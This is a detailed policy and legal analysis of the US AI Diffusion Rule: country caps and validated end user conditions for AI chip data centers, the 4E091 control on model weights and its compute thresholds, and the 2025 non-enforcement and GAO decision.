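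The Malaysian company YTL was developing a 500-megawatt data center campus in the state of Johor, with part of it for Nvidia chips. Even if AI systems used only a fifth of that power, the campus could hold about 70,000 H100s, more than Malaysia's entire cap.

These comparisons are rough, since companies change their plans and may take years to fill a site, but the gap is too large to be explained by errors in the power estimates. The caps left room for universities, public programs and mid-sized cloud companies, but not for the data centers that large companies were planning in India and Malaysia. Google and YTL would have had to become validated end users to build at that scale. The effect of the caps on large projects would therefore have depended mostly on how many owners BIS validated, how quickly, and what it required of them.

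## Validated data center owners and their security conditions

The owner of a large data center could avoid both the country caps and needing a license for each purchase if BIS approved it as a validated end user (VEU). In the Diffusion Rule, BIS offered this status in two forms. A universal VEU had to be based in Tier 1 and received a single authorization for data centers anywhere outside Tier 3. A national VEU could be based anywhere outside Tier 3 but needed a separate authorization for each country in which it operated.

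BIS grants VEU status to a buyer, whereas it grants a license for a particular sale. VEU status had no fixed end date, unlike a one-year chip license, and continued as long as the owner met BIS's conditions. It required an application to BIS, which most license exceptions do not. A company that failed to become a VEU could still apply for licenses.

The October 2024 data center program covered only countries where the chips already needed a license. King & Spalding's *New Data Center Validated End User Program Creates Pathway* (2024) includes Egypt, Qatar and Vietnam among its examples. The applicant's government had to give assurances to the United States, and BIS would set out the conditions in a letter to each approved owner, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). In January 2025, BIS opened the program to the remaining countries outside Tier 3, set limits on quantity and published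 a long list of standard conditions.

### Universal status and the percentage limits

BIS limited where a universal VEU could put its computing power:

- at most 25% outside Tier 1;
- at most 7% in any single country outside Tier 1;
- for companies based in the United States, at most 50% outside the United States.

The percentages applied to the total TPP of all advanced AI chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned. Chips that it rented from another company did not count toward the total or the share abroad.

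A US cloud company with one million H100-equivalents, or 15.8 billion TPP, would have had these limits:

| Location | Limit | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 50% | 500,000 or more |
| All Tier 2 countries together | At most 25% | 250,000 |
| Any one Tier 2 country | At most 7% | 70,000 |

The company would have to place chips in at least four Tier 2 countries to use the whole 250,000, because three could hold only 210,000. If it used the whole amount and kept just half of its chips at home, the remaining 250,000 would be in Tier 1 countries such as Japan or Germany.

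The company's limit of 70,000 H100s in one country is higher than the 50,000 that the country cap allowed for all licensed buyers together, but too low for some sites that companies were planning. To put 100,000 H100s in Malaysia, the company would need about 1.43 million worldwide. If it already had 70,000 there, it would have to add about 400,000 in other countries before it could install all of the remaining 30,000. Google's planned hub in Visakhapatnam could power about 700,000 H100s, so Google would have had to own about 10 million H100-equivalents to fill it with AI chips.

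A company could also exceed a percentage limit without moving any chips. If the US cloud company retired 200,000 old H100s at home, its 70,000 in Malaysia would rise from 7% of the total to 8.75%. BIS worded the limit as a ban on transferring or installing too large a share, so the company could probably have kept the Malaysian chips running but not added to them.

BIS did not explain how it chose the three percentages. They tied growth in Tier 2 to growth in Tier 1, since a company at the 25% limit had to add three chips in Tier 1 for each one it added in Tier 2.

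BIS planned to decide complete applications for universal status within 30 days, "as appropriate", and could not demand more than the standard conditions when it granted the status. Expansion was slower, because the owner had to notify BIS 180 days before the first shipment to a new data center and 60 days before moving chips from one country to another. BIS could then require a license for the move or impose extra conditions for entering the country. A universal VEU therefore had no unconditional right to build outside Tier 3, even if it stayed within the percentages.

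### National status and the growing allowance

A national VEU had a fixed allowance in each country where BIS approved it. Each quarter's amount was a running total that included chips from earlier quarters.

| Period | Allowance, million TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| April–June 2025 | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| July–September 2025 | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| October–December 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
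| January–March 2026 | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| April–June 2026 | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| July–September 2026 | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| October–December 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| All of 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

BIS based these amounts on the size of the clusters needed to train the largest AI models and on how fast it expected those clusters to grow. It set each allowance about 12 months, or one generation, behind the frontier, so the allowance for early 2026 should match the frontier of early 2025. If so, BIS estimated that a frontier cluster had about 120,000 H100s when it published the rule and expected that number to reach 320,000 a year later.

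The allowance limited how much computing power one owner could hold in one country, but not how much Tier 2 as a whole could have. In 2027, two national VEUs in India could have held 640,000 H100-equivalents between them, and one company with authorizations in five countries could have held 1.6 million.

Suppose a Tier 2 country's leading AI company, its "national champion", plans a site with 100,000 H100s. With licenses, it could get at most 50,000. As a national VEU, it could have 40,000 in early 2025 and all 100,000 by October 2025, and other buyers could still use the country's entire cap. If it wanted 100,000 B200s (3.6 billion TPP) instead, it couldn't install the last of them until October 2026.

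National status could be more generous than universal status. From July 2025 the champion could have 80,000 H100-equivalents at home, while the US cloud company with a million chips could have only 70,000 in the same country. By 2027 the champion's allowance would be more than four times the American company's, unless that company had grown. BIS allowed companies from anywhere outside Tier 3 to apply for national status, so an American company that wanted one very large foreign site could apparently have applied too. BIS applied the percentage limits only to universal VEUs.

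### What the chips could be used for

VEUs of both kinds had to agree not to train a model covered by the control on model weights at a site outside Tier 1 unless BIS gave permission. They also could not rent chips to a customer based outside Tier 1 for training such a model. The restriction on training would have mattered more each year. A cluster of 320,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about nine days, so by 2027 a national VEU would have had more than enough chips for a run of that size. To keep such training out of Tier 2, BIS would have relied on the owner's promise and on its own ability to detect a breach.

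Owners could rent out chips for running AI models and give customers access to a model over the internet. BIS said it would prohibit these services only if it put equivalent restrictions on computing power in the United States. Owners could also fine-tune a controlled model (train it further for a particular purpose), using up to 25% as many operations as the original training.

The permission to fine-tune would have been of little use to the champion at its own site, because another condition allowed a VEU to store controlled weights in a Tier 2 country only if a company based in a Tier 1 country owned or operated the facility. The champion would have had to find a partner, such as an American cloud company, to run the site, or do the fine-tuning in a Tier 1 country.

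BIS also made owners responsible for ensuring that nobody used the chips for military or intelligence bodies from Tier 3 countries, or for censorship, unlawful surveillance or other human rights abuses.

### The application

The company that owned the chips had to apply, even if someone else owned or guarded the building. It had to name any other companies whose cooperation it needed to meet the conditions, and those companies had to provide their own assurances. If a different company operated the chips, the operator needed VEU status as well. Read literally, the regulation required the operator to have the same kind of status as the owner, so an American universal VEU that ran chips for an Emirati owner would also have needed national status in the Emirates.

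The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* lists the information that applicants must provide. With the Diffusion Rule, BIS amended the supplement to ask about business with governments and armed forces in Tier 3, plans to keep certain Chinese equipment out of the data center, and training in export controls. WTTL's *Data Center Validated End User Program* shows that the October 2024 program required data centers in general to list their current and potential customers. BIS dropped this requirement for universal applicants, but national applicants still had to provide the list unless a law or other exceptional circumstance prevented it.

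National applicants had to explain how they could verify that their chips were still in the approved country. BIS gave the example of measuring ping times, meaning how long a chip takes to answer a message from a secure server nearby. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than two milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 200 kilometers from the server. A slow answer is much weaker evidence of the chip's location, because the network might be busy. The method also depends on knowing that the right chip sent the answer.

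BIS was inconsistent about the role of the applicant's government. In the section on applications, it wrote that the United States "may" seek assurances from the host government before approving a national VEU. But under the list of conditions, a Tier 2 company was eligible only if its government had an arrangement with the United States. BIS could revoke the company's status if either government ended the arrangement, so the company's access to chips would have depended on relations between the two governments as well as on its own conduct.

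### The security conditions

BIS put the standard conditions in Supplement No. 10 to Part 748. Many of them relied on existing US government standards.

To secure their buildings and data, owners had to meet the requirements for FedRAMP High, the strictest level in the US government's program for approving commercial cloud services. BIS added controls from NIST 800-53, the catalog of security measures that FedRAMP uses. An accredited outside assessor had to certify compliance every year, and only assessors who had already certified a cloud provider at the High level qualified. Server rooms could not have windows. Owners needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or a perimeter alarm system with a 15-minute response time. They also needed ways to detect tampering with the chips and procedures to prevent anyone from seizing them.

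The network security conditions focused on protecting the weights of controlled models. Owners had to store the weights on devices that no other organization used. They also had to work out how fast each connection to the weights needed to send out data, monitor the actual rate, and block any transfer that exceeded the limit. If the permitted rate would let someone extract the weights through a connection in six months or less, the owner had to restrict that connection to a narrow set of functions, such as answering users' questions.

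For a model whose weights take up one terabyte, the six-month threshold is about 63 kilobytes per second:

$$\frac{10^{12}\ \text{bytes}}{182.5 \times 86{,}400\ \text{seconds}} \approx 63{,}000\ \text{bytes per second}$$

Text for one chatbot user needs perhaps 400 bytes per second, so about 160 simultaneous users would reach the threshold. Most commercial services would therefore have needed the narrow type of connection, but many already used one.

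Owners had to screen anyone who could enter a data center without an escort. BIS wanted them to exclude people under US financial sanctions and anyone who had ever worked for a government, military or intelligence service in Tier 3. People who had worked for a private company based in Tier 3 needed additional checks. Lebanon, for example, was in Tier 3 because it is in Country Group D:5, so a technician in Dubai who had once worked for the Lebanese education ministry could not have entered without an escort. Owners also needed a program to detect employees who might steal data or help others steal it.

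Under the supply chain conditions, owners had to show that they no longer depended on advanced AI chips or advanced networking equipment from companies based in Tier 3, or on equipment that the US Federal Communications Commission had listed as a security risk. They had to track who held the chips during shipping, inspect them on arrival, and report any theft or loss to BIS within 30 days. When chips reached the end of their useful life, owners had to dispose of them in a way that BIS could verify.

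BIS also checked the owner's investors and business partners. A VEU could not have ties to certain foreign military or intelligence bodies, including joint research, and had to report all joint ventures with Tier 3 companies. Even a VEU from outside the United States had to follow the US rules on investing in sensitive Chinese technology.

A VEU also had to report investments it received from Tier 3. Investments below 1% or $1 million, whichever was lower, were exempt, but only if the company's shares traded mainly in Tier 1. For any company worth more than $100 million, the lower figure is $1 million, so a cloud company worth $1 trillion would have had to report a Chinese investor who held one millionth of its shares. Companies often cannot identify such small investors, because brokers and funds hold the shares on the investors' behalf.

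### Deadlines, reports and inspections

BIS gave owners until January 15, 2026 to meet the conditions in paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of the supplement, which cover the security of buildings and data, the security of AI systems and weights, and the screening of staff. The other conditions had the general compliance date of May 15, 2025. An owner could have won approval and received chips in 2025 by certifying that it would meet the delayed conditions by the January deadline.

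Read literally, the rule required owners to report to BIS four times a year, because it contained two sets of semiannual deadlines. One section set deadlines of January 15 and July 15 for an inventory of the chips received, and national VEUs also had to list their current customers. Supplement No. 10 set deadlines of February 1 and August 1 for a count of the chips at each site, including those of the owner's parents and subsidiaries. The contents overlap, so BIS may have meant a single semiannual report.

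Owners also had to keep records for five years, tell BIS if they stopped meeting any condition, and allow inspections of their records and sites. If an owner broke the conditions, BIS could revoke its status in one country or worldwide and deny it licenses.

### Cost and use

BIS did not publish an estimate of what the security conditions would cost. It estimated only the paperwork for the Diffusion Rule as a whole. It expected the rule to add 800 filings and an ordinary electronic filing to take about half an hour. These figures leave out guards, outside assessors, replacement network equipment and changes to buildings.

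The costs would probably have fallen most heavily on Tier 2 companies. The largest American cloud companies already ran some services at FedRAMP High because they served US government agencies. A company in India or the Gulf might have had no reason to learn the standard, and would have had about a year to meet it and find a qualified assessor. It might also have had to replace any Huawei equipment in its network. Windowless server rooms and guard patrols would have been minor expenses for a data center with billions of dollars' worth of chips.

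It is unclear whether any company applied for universal or national validated end user (VEU) status, or whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved any applications. Companies did not have to wait for the May compliance date, because BIS guidance made both authorizations available as soon as the agency published the rule. By the end of January, exporters could enter codes in the government's filing system for shipments to both kinds of VEU. The notice announcing the codes, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025), mistakenly called the two authorizations license exceptions.

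BIS could have decided an application for universal status in the four months before it announced the rescission, if it kept to its 30-day target. National status would have been harder to get in that time because the applicant's government might first have had to negotiate with the United States. Once BIS stopped enforcing the caps, companies in countries such as Poland and India had little reason to accept the security conditions.

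Owners in the Gulf still needed licenses under the older controls, so VEU status could have remained useful to them. But in July 2026, BIS used a separate list, *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740*, to approve two Emirati AI companies, G42 and Core42, and eight American companies to receive chips in the United Arab Emirates without a license. *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* still contained the VEU conditions that August.

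## The control on AI model weights

In the Diffusion Rule, BIS also created a control category, 4E091, for the weights of the most capable AI models. A company needed a license to export, reexport or transfer these weights anywhere in the world, unless an exclusion or exception applied.

BIS considered weights easier to divert than chips. Smuggling 25,000 H100s into China means getting many tonnes of equipment past customs, while a model's weights may fit on a portable drive, and a thief can send copies anywhere over the internet. The owner cannot take them back. BIS gave the example of a terrorist organization that could use an advanced model permanently after obtaining its weights once. Developers also build in safeguards so that their models refuse to help with, for example, biological weapons. Someone who holds the weights can remove these safeguards more easily than someone who only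 uses the model online.

A country that could not buy enough chips to train a frontier model might still steal one, so BIS wanted to control both.

### Counting to 10^26 operations

Category 4E091 covered models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Models trained with fewer operations were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers, so BIS didn't set the threshold lower. Government experts also expected models trained with about 10^26 operations to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

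BIS counted the operations in a model's initial training and in all later training, including fine-tuning, but not the work of collecting and preparing data. For a simple network, BIS calculated two operations per parameter when the model processes a piece of data, and four more when training adjusts the weights:

$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of pieces of training data. For a language model, these pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

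$$6 \times (405 \times 10^{9}) \times (15.6 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$$

That is 38% of the threshold. No open-weight model known at the time had used more.

BIS also anticipated that a developer might stay below 10^26 by training a small model on the outputs of a large one. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data to the model's total. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent training it as well. Suppose a company trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of them on unpublished text from a model with unpublished weights that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train. The total would be at least 1.1 × 10^26, so the new model would fall under 4E091.

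### The exclusion for open-weight models

The EAR do not cover published information. BIS applied this principle to weights, so a developer could publish a model of any size without a license. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that the benefits of open models currently outweighed their risks. Independent researchers could test open models for dangers, and small companies could use them to build products that the leading developers had not made, such as translation tools. BIS said it would keep monitoring the risks.

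Companies often train an open model further and keep the new weights private. BIS left these private versions outside the category if the additional training used no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of a training total, whichever was higher. BIS did not define that total clearly, but probably meant the operations used to train the original model. BIS gave the fixed amount as 2 × 10^25 in the preamble, but the regulation's figure prevails.

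This allowance would have made no difference in January 2025. A company could have added 2.5 × 10^25 operations to Llama 3.1 405B and reached only 6.3 × 10^25, well below the general threshold. The allowance would matter only once someone published a model trained with more than 7.5 × 10^25 operations.

### The exclusion for closed models behind the best open one

BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a more powerful one was free to download. It therefore planned to let the threshold for closed models rise as open models improved:

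$$\text{effective threshold} = \max\left(10^{26},\ C_{\text{open}}\right)$$

C_open was the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best open one, using the most efficient published methods. Capability was measured by combined results on widely used benchmarks. If matching the best open model took 4 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with fewer than that would no longer be controlled. To give exporters certainty, BIS said C_open should not fall when training methods improved.

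To claim this exclusion, a developer needed either published guidance from BIS or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy; it could not rely on its own benchmark results. Without such guidance or an opinion, it had to ask BIS for a classification.

The regulation also differed from the preamble, where BIS said it excluded closed models that were "less powerful" than the best open one. The exclusion in the regulation depended on how the number of operations used to train the closed model compared with C_open, not on how capable the model was. A company that used its computing power inefficiently could therefore have a weak model that remained controlled.

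### A US lab that hosts its model in India

License Exception AIA covered model weights as well as chips, but on different terms. The company receiving the weights had to be headquartered in Tier 1 and could be located anywhere outside Tier 3. For example, a US lab that trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations in Texas could send the weights to its Indian subsidiary without a license and run the model in Mumbai, so that Indian customers got faster answers. The data center had to meet the conditions on building security, network security and staff screening that BIS had written for validated end users, although it did not need validated status.

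Read literally, the rule required the same security for weights stored in Germany or Japan, because the part of the exception without security conditions covered only chips and related technology. The certificate and notices that went with chip shipments did not apply to weights, so BIS could have known where a large cluster was without knowing which models were stored there.

If the Mumbai data center failed the security conditions, the lab would have needed a license, and it could not have been sure which policy BIS would apply to its application. The regulation set a presumption of denial only for recipients headquartered outside Tier 1. One passage in the preamble extended the presumption to every destination outside Tier 1, and another extended it to every application.

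The lab could not have used the exception to give the weights to an Indian bank that wanted to run the model on its own computers. It would have needed a license, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. But the bank could have used the model through an app or a programming interface, because BIS imposed no new restrictions on either. This was consistent with BIS's older position on hosted software. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had long held that letting foreigners use software on a US server is not an export, as long as they cannot download the software or receive its code.

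The EAR can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen at a US lab as an export to that person's country. BIS exempted permanent employees of companies headquartered in Tier 1 from the new worldwide requirement, so an Indian engineer permanently employed at such a company's lab in Texas could have worked with the weights.

### A Polish lab that trains on Nvidia chips

US export controls would not normally apply to a model that a foreign company had trained abroad, but BIS wrote a foreign direct product rule for model weights. The rule treated a data center as a factory and its chips as major components of that factory. If the chips were subject to the EAR and belonged to one of the listed categories, a 4E091 model trained on them was subject to the EAR too. For example, a Polish lab with 25,000 licensed H100s in Warsaw, half of Poland's cap, could train a 4E091 model in a few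 months, and that model would be subject to the EAR.

An H100 is subject to the EAR even if it is made in Taiwan, so training on one would have made the Polish model subject to the EAR too. The chips that had this effect included the less powerful ones in 3A090.b, which Polish companies could buy without a license. The model would have remained subject to the EAR even after further training on uncontrolled chips.

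Being subject to the EAR did not mean that the lab needed a license for everything it did with the model:

| What the lab wants to do | Treatment under 4E091 |
|---|---|
| Run the model in Warsaw and sell access online | No license needed |
| Publish the weights | No license needed |
| Send the weights to a German company in Germany | No license needed if the storage site meets the security conditions |
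| Sell the weights to another Polish company | License needed; presumption of denial |
| Move the weights to its own data center in Germany | License needed; presumption of denial |

The lab could have published its weights for anyone in the world to use, including people in China, but it would have needed a license to sell them privately to a local company. BIS accepted this difference because it considered open models less dangerous at the time. However, the difference would have given a Tier 2 developer with a model above the threshold a reason to publish its weights.

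The lab might instead have rented chips from a cloud provider in the United States. BIS did not prohibit this, but it added red flag 28 to its list of signs that a transaction may lead to a violation. A provider that helped train a 4E091 model for a customer headquartered outside Tier 1 was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. If so, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the customer to get one. BIS warned that a provider could otherwise be aiding a violation. Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes the red flag as concerning US subsidiaries of foreign companies, but the regulation's wording also included customers with no US subsidiary.

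A data center in Germany that had received its chips under License Exception AIA would have needed permission from BIS to rent them to the lab for this training.

### Training compute as a measure of capability

BIS called the number of training operations a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. It cited a consensus that more computing power improves performance "given a fixed model architecture". This condition matters because developers keep changing their designs and methods. BIS acknowledged elsewhere in the preamble that private advances had let closed developers get better results from the same computing power, and said it would consider better measures as they became available.

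xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, a month after BIS published the rule. It was the first model widely estimated to have passed the threshold of 10^26 operations, and the research group Epoch AI estimated its training at several times that amount. xAI's cluster of about 100,000 H100s could complete 10^26 operations in about a month. Most other leading developers do not publish their totals, but they have clusters of similar size or larger, so their best models of 2026 very probably passed the threshold as well.

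Prominent open models used far less compute. Their figures below come from applying the 6 × N × D formula to numbers their developers published, counting only the parameters active for each token. The figures leave out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and learns from its results.

| Model | Released | Training operations | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
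| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Open |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Open |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | Several times 10^26 | Closed at release |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 | Open |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | January 2026 | About 6 × 10^24 | Open |

DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on DeepSeek-V3 and published it on January 20, 2025, five days after the Diffusion Rule. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's closed model o1 on several mathematics and programming benchmarks. Training DeepSeek-V3 had taken about 3% of the number of operations BIS set as its threshold.

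Efficient open models like these would have left the effective threshold at 10^26 operations. If someone can match the best open model with 6 × 10^24 operations, C_open is far below 10^26, however capable that model is. A closed model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations could therefore have been worse than a free Chinese one and still have needed a license, the result BIS had wanted to avoid. As clusters grew, more closed models would have passed 10^26.

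It is unclear whether any open model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations by the time BIS removed the category. Elon Musk said in August 2025 that xAI would release Grok 3's weights in about six months. Even that release might not have raised the threshold for closed models, because BIS would have had to use the number of operations needed to match Grok 3 with the most efficient published methods, rather than the number xAI had used.

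Training compute was also a poor guide to the relative capabilities of closed models. In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it described as its largest model so far. GPT-4.5 solved about 37% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition for high school students, while OpenAI's smaller reasoning model o3-mini solved about 87%. GPT-4.5 had other strengths, such as broader factual knowledge, but a compute threshold meant to catch dangerous capabilities could have missed a smaller model that was better at some of them. The threshold was better at identifying developers with very large clusters, which was a fair approximation of the frontier for a first rule in early 2025. It would have become less accurate each year without a working way to adjust it.

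BIS never enforced category 4E091, and Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule removed it. BIS does not appear to have replaced it. Morrison Foerster mentions no new category for weights, and the agency's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the new controls only in terms of chips and servers.

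## Announced as rescinded, still in the regulations

In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced a plan to rescind the Diffusion Rule and told its staff not to enforce it in the meantime. Unlike a suspension or repeal, neither step changed the regulations. Many people nonetheless thought the department had already ended the rule. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), for example, reported that the department "has rescinded" it.

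| Step | Do the regulations still require compliance? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announcing a rescission | Yes | The Diffusion Rule, May 2025 |
| Declining to enforce | Yes, but the agency does not pursue violations | The Diffusion Rule, May 2025 to November 2026 |
| Suspending | No, until the suspension ends | BIS's rule on affiliates, from November 2025 |
| Repealing | No | Most of the Diffusion Rule, November 2026 |

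An agency normally suspends or repeals a rule by publishing another one. BIS did this with a different export control, which it expanded in September 2025 to cover affiliates of certain listed companies. In November, BIS (2025) published a rule suspending that change for a year, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continued the suspension through January 10, 2027. The published rules let exporters look up which text applied and until when.

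BIS could have suspended the Diffusion Rule in the same way. It noted in the 2026 extension that the Export Control Reform Act lets it make such changes without seeking public comment first, so a suspension need not have taken months. BIS did not explain why it used a press release instead. It may have expected only a short gap between the press release and a formal notice, since Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reported that the department planned to publish one "shortly".

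### The press release of May 13, 2025

BIS said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with new requirements, and harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". These were policy objections. BIS did not argue that the rule was unlawful, and it did not estimate the rule's costs.

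Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had instructed enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS planned to publish a regulation "formalizing the rescission" and to issue a replacement later. On the same day, it released three guidance documents, on Huawei chips, the training of Chinese AI models, and diversion.

The department "announced" a rescission in the web version of its press release, dated May 13, but "initiated" one in the PDF version, dated May 12. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), a law firm's alert, used "initiated" on May 13 and added three days later that BIS had published an updated press release. BIS may have changed the verb in that update, but it does not seem to have explained the difference.

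"Initiated" was more accurate, because BIS had only begun to remove the rule. The agency's entry in the government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda, quoted by Chemical Facility Security News, was clearer than either version. BIS wrote that it "intends to rescind portions" of the changes, so it had not yet acted and did not necessarily mean to remove them all.

### The GAO decision

In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the press release was a rule under the Congressional Review Act (CRA). This 1996 law requires agencies to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before it can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to cancel the rule.

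The CRA's definition of a rule covers agency statements with future effect that implement, interpret or prescribe law or policy, so a press release can qualify. The act exempts rules addressed to particular parties, rules about an agency's own management or staff, and procedural rules that do not substantially affect anyone outside the agency.

GAO published its answer, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, on May 12, 2026. GAO considered the planned rescission separately from the order not to enforce the framework.

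Commerce argued that nothing in the press release was final. It relied on a test that courts use to decide whether someone can sue over an agency's action. Under that test, the agency must have finished making its decision, and the decision must have legal consequences. GAO replied that the test applies to lawsuits, not congressional oversight. But GAO also distinguishes finished decisions from preliminary ones, and it agreed that the planned rescission was not final. Commerce had not taken the steps needed to repeal the Diffusion Rule, so Congress had no repeal to review.

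GAO disagreed about the order not to enforce, which it considered a final decision. It noted that Commerce had not issued the order as a draft, asked for comments or identified any larger process it belonged to. These facts are weak evidence that the order was final, because BIS can change export controls without asking for comments. The order's content was a better reason to consider it final, since BIS had already told its staff not to enforce the rule against anyone and no further decision was needed.

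Commerce also argued that it had only told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. It cited two decisions in which GAO had accepted similar arguments, one on the Justice Department's "zero-tolerance" policy of prosecuting illegal entry and the other on the end of a program that returned some migrants to Mexico. GAO answered that existing immigration law set the migrants' rights and obligations in both cases, and that the agencies had not changed them.

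GAO saw a closer parallel in its January 2026 decision on the National Credit Union Administration. That agency had told certain credit unions in a press statement that they no longer had to report overdraft fee income. GAO had found that the statement changed the credit unions' obligations, and it reached the same conclusion about exporters.

This reasoning is open to challenge. GAO held that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, but also that the refusal to enforce it altered exporters' rights and obligations. The regulations required the same things of exporters after the press release as before, much as immigration law did in the Justice Department case. But BIS had stopped enforcing a whole set of requirements, for everyone and with no end date, which is hard to describe as a choice about which violations to pursue first. Commerce also weakened its own case by telling GAO that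 the policy would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which a purely internal instruction would not have.

GAO decided that Commerce should have sent the press release to Congress before putting the policy into effect. The decision did not require BIS to start punishing exporters, and GAO, as part of the legislative branch, cannot order Commerce to act. A private lawsuit would also have had little chance of success, because the CRA limits judicial review and most appeals courts that have considered the limit have read it broadly. GAO expressed no view on whether the Diffusion Rule was good policy.

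Commerce does not appear to have acted on the decision. Pillsbury reported afterward that BIS had not submitted the press release or indicated whether it would.

On May 18, Warren placed GAO's decision in the Congressional Record, which the Senate has treated as a substitute for submission by the agency. Senators can then introduce a resolution canceling the rule, but nobody appears to have introduced one about the press release.

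Such a resolution would have needed President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. It could have canceled the blanket policy and barred BIS from adopting one in substantially the same form, but BIS would still have chosen which cases to bring. In March 2026, Warren and six other senators did introduce such a resolution, the U.S. Senate's *S. J. RES. 112* (2026), to cancel the suspension of the affiliates rule. BIS had submitted that suspension to Congress. The resolution reached the Senate's calendar, according to wtfvote.us' *A joint resolution providing for congressional disapproval* (2026).

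### What an exporter risked

Suppose an American company shipped 5,000 H100s (79 million TPP) to a Polish-owned cloud company in Poland in September 2025. The shipment was far above the yearly limit of 26.9 million TPP for small orders, so the regulations required a license. The seller did not apply for one because BIS had said it would not enforce the requirement.

Pillsbury notes that the government has five years to bring a case under the Export Control Reform Act. The seller could face a case until September 2030, more than a year and a half into the next presidential term. A civil penalty can be as high as twice the value of the transaction. If the chips cost $30,000 each, the sale would be worth $150 million and the maximum penalty would be $300 million.

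The seller was very unlikely to pay anything close to that. It could argue that it had relied on BIS's public statement, and courts are reluctant to let the government punish people for doing what officials said they could do. A future administration would also have trouble explaining why it had picked this sale, since sellers that stopped collecting certificates may have broken the rule with many ordinary sales to close allies. Even a German company buying chips in Germany had to sign a certificate to avoid the license requirement.

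BIS made it even harder to bring a later case for violating the Diffusion Rule when it removed most of the rule in November 2026. Removing a requirement does not normally excuse earlier violations, but BIS said that the rule "has never been enforced" and described the removal as formalizing the rescission it had announced in 2025.

General Prohibition 10 also put other companies at risk. It bans dealing in an item while knowing that an export violation has occurred in connection with it. A firm that maintained the Polish company's servers, or a bank that financed them, might have known that the seller had no license. The regulations, not BIS's enforcement plans, determined whether the sale was a violation. After the GAO decision, Pillsbury advised companies to keep checking their transactions against the Diffusion Rule and to decide how much risk they would accept.

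BIS also did not say in the press release whether sellers could still use the Diffusion Rule's license exceptions. A company sending 1,000 H100s to a Saudi university could have relied on the exception for small orders, which was still in the regulations. Applying for a license was safer, because the exception might have been rescinded with the rest of the rule, in which case the older license requirement for Saudi Arabia applied.

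The press release posed the greatest risk to sellers who thought it also applied to requirements older than the Diffusion Rule. The table compares three unlicensed sales in September 2025, each of 5,000 H100s.

| Buyer | Did the regulations require a license? | Was BIS enforcing the requirement? | Risk to the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish company in Poland | Yes | No | Low, but lasting until September 2030 |
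| Emirati company in the United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes; the country had needed licenses since 2023 | High |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | Yes | BIS later said yes; some sellers had been unsure | High if BIS investigates past sales |

### Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies

BIS originally put the 2023 license requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries in section 744.23 of the EAR, which restricts sales to certain users. The requirement covered the chips in 3A090.a and the less powerful ones in 3A090.b.

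The Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement covered 3A090.a chips, so BIS no longer needed a separate provision for Chinese subsidiaries buying them. It moved that part of the 2023 requirement into the worldwide one in section 742.6 and left the part about 3A090.b chips in section 744.23.

When BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, the older license requirement for the most powerful chips existed only in text that the rule had introduced. The order to enforcement staff covered the whole rule and made no exception for older requirements that BIS had moved into it. As Crowell & Moring explains, exporters became unsure whether BIS had suspended the older requirement along with the new ones.

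If it had, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia would have needed a license for the less powerful chips but not for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. BIS is very unlikely to have wanted this.

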